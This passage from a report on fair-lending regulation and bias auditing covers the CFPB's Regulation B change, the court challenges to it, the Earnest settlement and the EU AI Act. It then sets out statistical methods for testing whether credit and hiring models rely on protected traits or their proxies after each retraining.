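Lenders still have reasons to test. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims, and some state laws do too. The change to Regulation B therefore matters most for non-housing credit, such as car loans, credit cards and personal loans. Courts could also decide that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact, regardless of Regulation B. One anonymous commenter predicted that banks would keep their compliance programmes largely unchanged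 for reasons like these. The interviews cast doubt on that prediction, since participants worried more about examiners than about lawsuits.

### The bureau's reasoning and the critics' reply

The bureau bases its main argument on the wording of the Act, which forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected trait. The Supreme Court has found disparate impact in laws whose wording refers to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit law has no such phrase. When regulators recognised disparate impact in 1977, they relied only on congressional reports, which the bureau considers too weak to override the text.

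Critics reply that one section of the Fair Housing Act also lacks such a phrase, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. This is probably their best legal argument, because that section also deals with lending and its wording is close to the credit law's. The bureau answers that the Court explained this part of its decision only briefly, and that the section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. The bureau finds no similar exemption in the credit law.

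The critics also point to the Act's rule on punitive damages, under which courts consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The bureau reads the rule as referring to degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate purpose. Two federal appeals courts have found that the Act covers disparate impact, and two more have assumed it does without deciding, but the bureau says none of them analysed the text closely.

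The bureau also worries that lenders who fear liability will consider race when they set policies, which could be unconstitutional, or avoid new methods that might expand credit. Critics answer that intent is very hard to prove, especially when an AI model makes the decision. The bureau responds that intentional proxies are still banned, and that Congress chose any gap this leaves. That doesn't address the critics' practical point, because accidental proxies can also lead to loan denials.

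Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the proposal, but the bureau adopted it unchanged.

### Court challenges

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. They argue that the bureau misread the Act and exceeded its authority. They also consider the rule invalid because of how the bureau's acting director was appointed, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

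The consultancies have a commercial interest in the outcome because lenders hire such firms to check compliance with fair lending law. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect.

The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, objecting to all three parts of the rule. Rouzer (2026) describes the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

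Some states are also resisting the change in federal policy. On 17 September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

### The Earnest settlement

A settlement from July 2025 shows how a state can act against a suspected proxy. Earnest, a student lender, had included the Cohort Default Rate in its model for refinancing student loans. The US Department of Education calculates this rate for each college from how often its former students default. Two applicants with the same income and credit history could get different scores if their colleges had different default rates.

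In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the variable, which Earnest used until September 2017, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants. People had chosen the model's variables and weights, and the Attorney General alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest also allegedly designed a later model partly to replicate decisions made with the earlier one, which could have carried any bias forward.

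Until June 2023, Earnest also allegedly rejected applicants automatically if they were not citizens and had no green card. Staff allegedly chose the reasons for rejections from a menu that did not always include the college variables, so some applicants received inaccurate explanations and couldn't have known that their college had counted against them.

Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation. It agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and college rankings in any current or future model. It must also test its lending models every year and after events such as a model update, keep records of the data and settings behind each model, and report to the state for several years.

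The settlement is weak evidence about how much harm the variable caused. No court tested the allegations, and the document doesn't give the size of the disparities. It also doesn't report whether the default rate still predicted repayment among borrowers of the same race, which a test for a close proxy would examine. The ban covers only two named variables, so the required testing may matter more if other inputs carry similar information about applicants' colleges.

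The state based its case partly on the federal credit law, and the new Regulation B would make that part harder to argue today. But the state also alleged that using the variable was unfair under Massachusetts consumer protection law, which the federal rule doesn't change.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies before anyone shows that their models have caused harm. It classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

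Under EU law, the developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The developer must also examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Under strict conditions, it may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Many US lenders do not give their model developers access to such data.

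Companies that use these systems must also monitor how they perform and tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Lenders must assess a credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act sets no minimum adverse impact ratio and prescribes no particular test for proxies, so companies' testing methods may vary as much as those of US lenders.

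The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for credit and hiring systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

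## Testing a model again after each retraining

The settlement with Earnest requires the lender to test its models once a year and after each update. New York City's hiring law lets an employer rely on an audit for up to a year, during which a vendor could retrain the tool several times. An audit from before retraining is only useful if the new version relies on roughly the same features as the old one. Comparing the versions' accuracy is a poor way to check this, because equally accurate versions can rely on different features.

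### Same training data, different reliance

Training a neural network involves some chance. A number called the random seed determines, among other things, the network's starting weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters by pretraining BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuning each network 20 times, producing 100 models for each task.

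In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, so by the usual measure they were nearly interchangeable. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a pronoun task, accuracy varied only from 96.0 to 96.5%, while the same kind of correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. (These correlations show how closely a model follows occupational statistics, not how large its preferences are.)

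D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in other situations. In their tests, accuracy was not clearly related to stereotyping, so a developer could not have used it to choose the less stereotyped models. The pretraining seed also mattered, as models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT tended to resemble one another in the pronoun task.

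The researchers found the same problem in networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. They changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two networks that differed only in their random seed were affected to very different degrees, and most of the changed decisions were not common to both. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day was just as accurate, so that information was not necessary for the others' accuracy.

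Random seeds matter less for simpler credit models. A standard logistic regression fitted twice to the same table gives the same weights. But lenders retrain on new data, and if two columns are nearly identical, a small change in the data can shift weight from one to the other.

### The range of reliance among good models

If many models are about equally good, an auditor can ask how much any of them could rely on a feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with a measure for one model, the permutation ratio:

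$$\text{permutation ratio} = \frac{\text{average error after shuffling the feature}}{\text{average error before shuffling}}.$$

Shuffling gives each person someone else's value for the feature, so the feature keeps its overall distribution but no longer carries information about the person. A ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the error.

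Model class reliance is the range of this ratio across all models of a chosen type whose error is close to that of a reference model. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Fisher and colleagues couldn't inspect it, so they calculated model class reliance for models trained to predict its scores for violent reoffending, using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They included models whose error was at most about 10% above the reference model's.

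| Features shuffled together | Ratio for the reference model | Lowest ratio among good models | Highest ratio among good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 | 3.61 |

An audit of the reference model alone would find little reliance on race and sex. But another model that met the same standard could rely on them enough that shuffling their values would raise its error by 56%, and a third could not use them at all. Every model that met the standard had to rely on the other three features.

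Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest part in COMPAS scores. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of the models that imitate COMPAS well relies on these traits, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. They acknowledge that prior convictions may be a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups.

The range may be more useful to a lender that owns its model. If the next version is of the same type and about as accurate, and the borrowers haven't changed much, its ratio should fall within the range. A wide range is a reason to test every version. The calculation is practical for linear models and some more flexible ones, but Fisher and colleagues had no general method for neural networks.

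The permutation ratio can also be misleading when the outcome, such as default, is hard to predict. In the example with two postcodes, the postcode-only model has an average squared error of 0.1266, and shuffling postcode raises this to 0.1284. The ratio is only 1.014, although postcode determines every decision. An auditor should therefore also measure how much the predictions change when a feature is shuffled.

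### Changes over time

The seed experiments used the same data throughout, but lenders and employers retrain on new data, which can further change which features a model relies on. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) compares a fixed fraud model with one retrained every month, using simulated card transactions. The study measured how much the distribution of SHAP importance changed over time, on a scale where 0 means no change. Across all transactions, the average was 0.012 for the fixed model and 0.037 for the retrained one. For fraudulent transactions, the averages were 0.057 and 0.074. This was an exploratory test of one classifier, so it can't show how much a typical lender's model would change.

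*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a smaller difference. In the first test period, the top five features accounted for 18% of total importance in a model trained on the full history and 15 to 17% in models retrained on shorter periods. This share measures how concentrated importance is, so it could stay the same even if different features became important.

Disparities can also change over time. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) followed a credit model across several test years. The racial gap in favourable predictions varied between about 1 and 3 percentage points, and the gap in how often the model correctly identified people with good outcomes varied between 1 and 8 points. Both gaps changed most in 2020–2021, when variables about employment became more influential, but this resulted from a recession that the study simulated.

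A system can also become less fair when nobody retrains it. *Fairness Drift* (2026) studies property valuations that stay fixed between reassessments while prices rise faster in some neighbourhoods than in others. Relative price changes alone determine which properties become over- or undervalued. Reassessment did not always fix this. In the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest, the new values were too high if price trends later reversed and too low if they continued.

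Employers that use a provider's language model may not know that it has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The first test, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the same service.

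The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Given identical prompts, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four fifths as large. The 2025 test did not record which model the provider had used, so Facchini can't be certain what changed. In both cases that could be checked, providers failed to give the notice they had promised before changing or retiring a model.

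If how much a model favours certain universities can change while the model's name stays the same, an employer can't assume that its treatment of applicants' names or neighbourhoods will stay constant. The comparison is imperfect, because an elite university isn't a protected trait and investment isn't hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that the widely used fairness toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn report only on a single point in time.

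### When another feature takes over

Drop-one analysis is a common way to test a feature's importance. The lender removes the feature, retrains the model and measures what changes. The test can fail because of substitution, where another feature takes the place of the missing one.

Suppose the loan file in the postcode example also records which bank branch each applicant uses. The branch matches the applicant's postcode 90% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to group. Of the people who use branch A, 90% live in postcode A, where 80% belong to group 1, and 10% live in postcode B, where 20% do. Group 1's share at branch A is therefore

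$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%.$$

Since 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 default, a model whose only input is the branch predicts a default rate of 17.4% at branch A and 12.6% at branch B.

| Columns in the model | Predicted default rates | Gap | Average squared error | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode and branch | 18% and 12% | 6 points | 0.1266 | 0.25 |
| Postcode only | 18% and 12% | 6 points | 0.1266 | 0.25 |
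| Branch only | 17.4% and 12.6% | 4.8 points | 0.1269 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 15% for everyone | 0 | 0.1275 | Everyone gets the same decision |

Dropping the branch changes nothing. Dropping postcode barely changes the error and shrinks the predicted gap from 6 points to only 4.8. A lender that drops one column at a time could conclude that neither matters much, although together they account for everything the model predicts.

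Fisher and colleagues explain that the test goes wrong because it compares two different models, so it measures how much the training procedure needs a feature, not how much either model relies on it. The original model relies heavily on postcode and not at all on the branch.

The example also shows that retraining can make an audit's findings out of date. An auditor who tested the original model for reliance on the branch would correctly find none. If the lender then deleted postcode to make the model fairer and retrained it, the new version would rely entirely on the branch. The auditor should therefore drop related columns together and test every remaining column again after each deletion.

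### An audit in five steps

The methods described so far could be combined into one audit, which a lender or employer would repeat after each retraining.

1. **Probe the representation before fine-tuning.** If the model starts from a pretrained network, the auditor measures the extractability of each protected trait, as a warning of possible reliance.
2. **Test the inputs and their combinations.** The auditor tests each input for proxy capacity and for being a close proxy, and measures how well all the inputs together predict the trait. The thresholds should be fixed before anyone sees the results.
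3. **Compare the old and new versions on the same fixed cases.** Any difference must then come from the model and not from a change in who applied. The auditor also looks at the people whose decisions changed and checks which features they share.
4. **Run paired applications.** These should use cues that occur in real applications to that lender or employer, along with a change that ought to affect the result.
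5. **Search for less discriminatory alternatives.** The developer retrains with different inputs, settings and seeds, then compares disparities among the models that are accurate enough.

Underspecification makes the last step more promising. If models that differ only in their random seed can be equally accurate but rely on gender to different degrees, a developer may be able to find one that relies on gender less and is just as accurate, provided the improvement also appears on new cases.

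| Step | What the auditor needs | Evidence from credit or hiring models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe before fine-tuning | The model's internal values and people's traits | No published study appears to have tested whether this predicts reliance in a deployed lending or hiring model |
| Test single inputs | Data on inputs, traits and outcomes | The monitor did this for Upstart |
| Test combinations | The same data, and the model itself to see whether it uses them | The monitor could not test interactions inside Upstart's model |
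| Compare versions | Outputs of both versions for the same people, their traits and, for error rates, their outcomes | Upstart compares accuracy before a model update, but the test of fairness comparisons described below used simulations and census data |
| Run paired applications | Outputs only | Many tests of general language models, but none of the name-swap audits covered a model fine-tuned on an employer's own decisions |
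| Search for alternatives | Training data and the ability to retrain | The monitor's search at Upstart, with one small test on later loans |

Nobody appears to have tested all five steps together on a credit or hiring model. An outside auditor who sees only the model's outputs can submit paired applications and, if the old version is still available, compare how the two versions treat them. This can detect reliance on a cue the auditor thought to test, but would probably miss reliance on an unexpected combination of features.

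Some systems return a score, and others return only a decision. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats tests based on scores as approximate substitutes for tests of the decisions. For example, if everyone in one group scores 50, and half of another group scores 0 and half 100, the average scores are equal, but with a cut-off of 60 the system would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second.

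### Comparing two versions

Testing both versions on the same people removes one source of error, but the comparison can still be wrong. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies audits that compare an updated model with the original. For each model, the auditor measures the gap between two groups, such as the difference in how often the model approves reliable borrowers in each group. The auditor then subtracts the old gap from the new one.

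Auditors usually record the size of a gap and ignore its direction. Chance differences in either direction then count as positive, so the average estimate is above zero even when the true gap is zero. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the old model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the old model appears on average to have a gap of about 2 points. The audit therefore reports an average increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more stable but doesn't remove this bias.

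The statistical method also affects what an audit concludes. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits, each with 1,250 people in each of ten periods, and looked for changes of more than half a percentage point. They analysed the same data with two standard ways of calculating a margin of error. One method gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, while the other gave 376 correct and 43 wrong, including 13 false findings that the update had reduced the gap. Most audits were inconclusive with either method, so a lender that reports no clear change may have tested too few people.

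A smaller gap between groups isn't always an improvement. In census data on employment, Ceross and Zhu found that updating a model narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when they weighted the records to represent the population. The false positive rate for Black people rose either way. An audit should therefore report each group's results as well as the gap.

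In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) try to identify in advance which updates would leave the gap in approval rates unchanged. Their auditor sees the current model's outputs and knows what kinds of model the owner might switch to, but doesn't need to know how the current model works. This could let a lender update its model without starting a new audit each time.

But a constant gap doesn't guarantee that the model still treats people the same way. In the postcode example, a lender that approves everyone in postcode B and no one in A has a gap of 60 points. If it switched to approving everyone in A and no one in B, the gap would still be 60 points, but the other group would be at a disadvantage.

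### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose 10% of the pairs in a paired-application test get different outcomes and the net gap is 2 percentage points. The model then favours the first applicant in 6% of pairs and the second in 4%. The number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.10}{0.02^2} = 1{,}960.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the gap when there is one (80% power). To detect a gap of 1 point, about the size of several that Gao and colleagues found, the auditor would need 7,840 pairs. Random variation in a language model's answers also raises the number of pairs needed, because it makes more pairs differ for reasons unrelated to the cue.

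Detecting a change between versions takes more pairs than detecting a gap in one version. If each version gives different outcomes in 10% of pairs, and these pairs are unrelated between versions, the auditor needs about 3,920 pairs to detect a 2-point change. The auditor needs fewer if mostly the same pairs get different outcomes in both versions.

### Testing every month

An employer might run this test every month on new pairs. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model is fair, so the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve independent tests is

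$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 46\%.$$

One remedy is to make each test stricter by dividing the 5% equally among the twelve tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm over the year below 5%. But each test then needs about 3,400 pairs instead of 1,960 to have the same chance of finding a 2-point gap. The auditor also has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

Sequential testing avoids this by adding up the evidence as it arrives. In Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, the auditor imagines starting with $1 and betting that the model favours one group. The researchers designed the method for a stream of predictions about people from two groups, but the same calculation works for pairs. After pair $t$, the auditor's wealth is

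$$K_t = K_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t^1 - Y_t^2)\right),$$

where $Y_t^1$ and $Y_t^2$ are 1 if the first and second applicants get a yes and 0 otherwise. The stake $\lambda_t$ is the share of the money that the auditor bets, chosen before seeing the result. A negative stake is a bet on the second group.

With a stake of 0.2, wealth rises by 20% when only the first applicant gets a yes and falls by 20% when only the second does. It doesn't change when both get the same answer. After 30 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second, $1 becomes about $25.

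If the model is fair, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the auditor's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every pair, for as long as the system is in use, and report a gap as soon as wealth reaches $20. In the example with a 2-point gap, an auditor who knew the best stake (0.2) would need about 1,500 pairs on average, though some audits would take far longer. In practice, the auditor has to estimate a good stake from earlier results, which takes more pairs.

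Chugg and colleagues compared this betting method with repeated ordinary tests on credit-default, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the repeated tests produced far too many false alarms. With a correction, they usually took longer than the betting method to detect an unfair model. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, as might happen when a lender retrains. The betting method still detected the unfairness and kept false alarms within the limit.

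The basic version tests whether the gap is exactly zero, so with enough data it would eventually report a gap too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues also give a version that ignores gaps below a chosen size. If a gap opens after one retraining and closes after the next, the method may miss it.

After an alarm, the auditor has to run the same pairs through each version of the model to find the version responsible, then change one feature at a time to find the feature. A lender that stores its old models can do this, but an employer that rents a language model can't if the provider has retired the old version.
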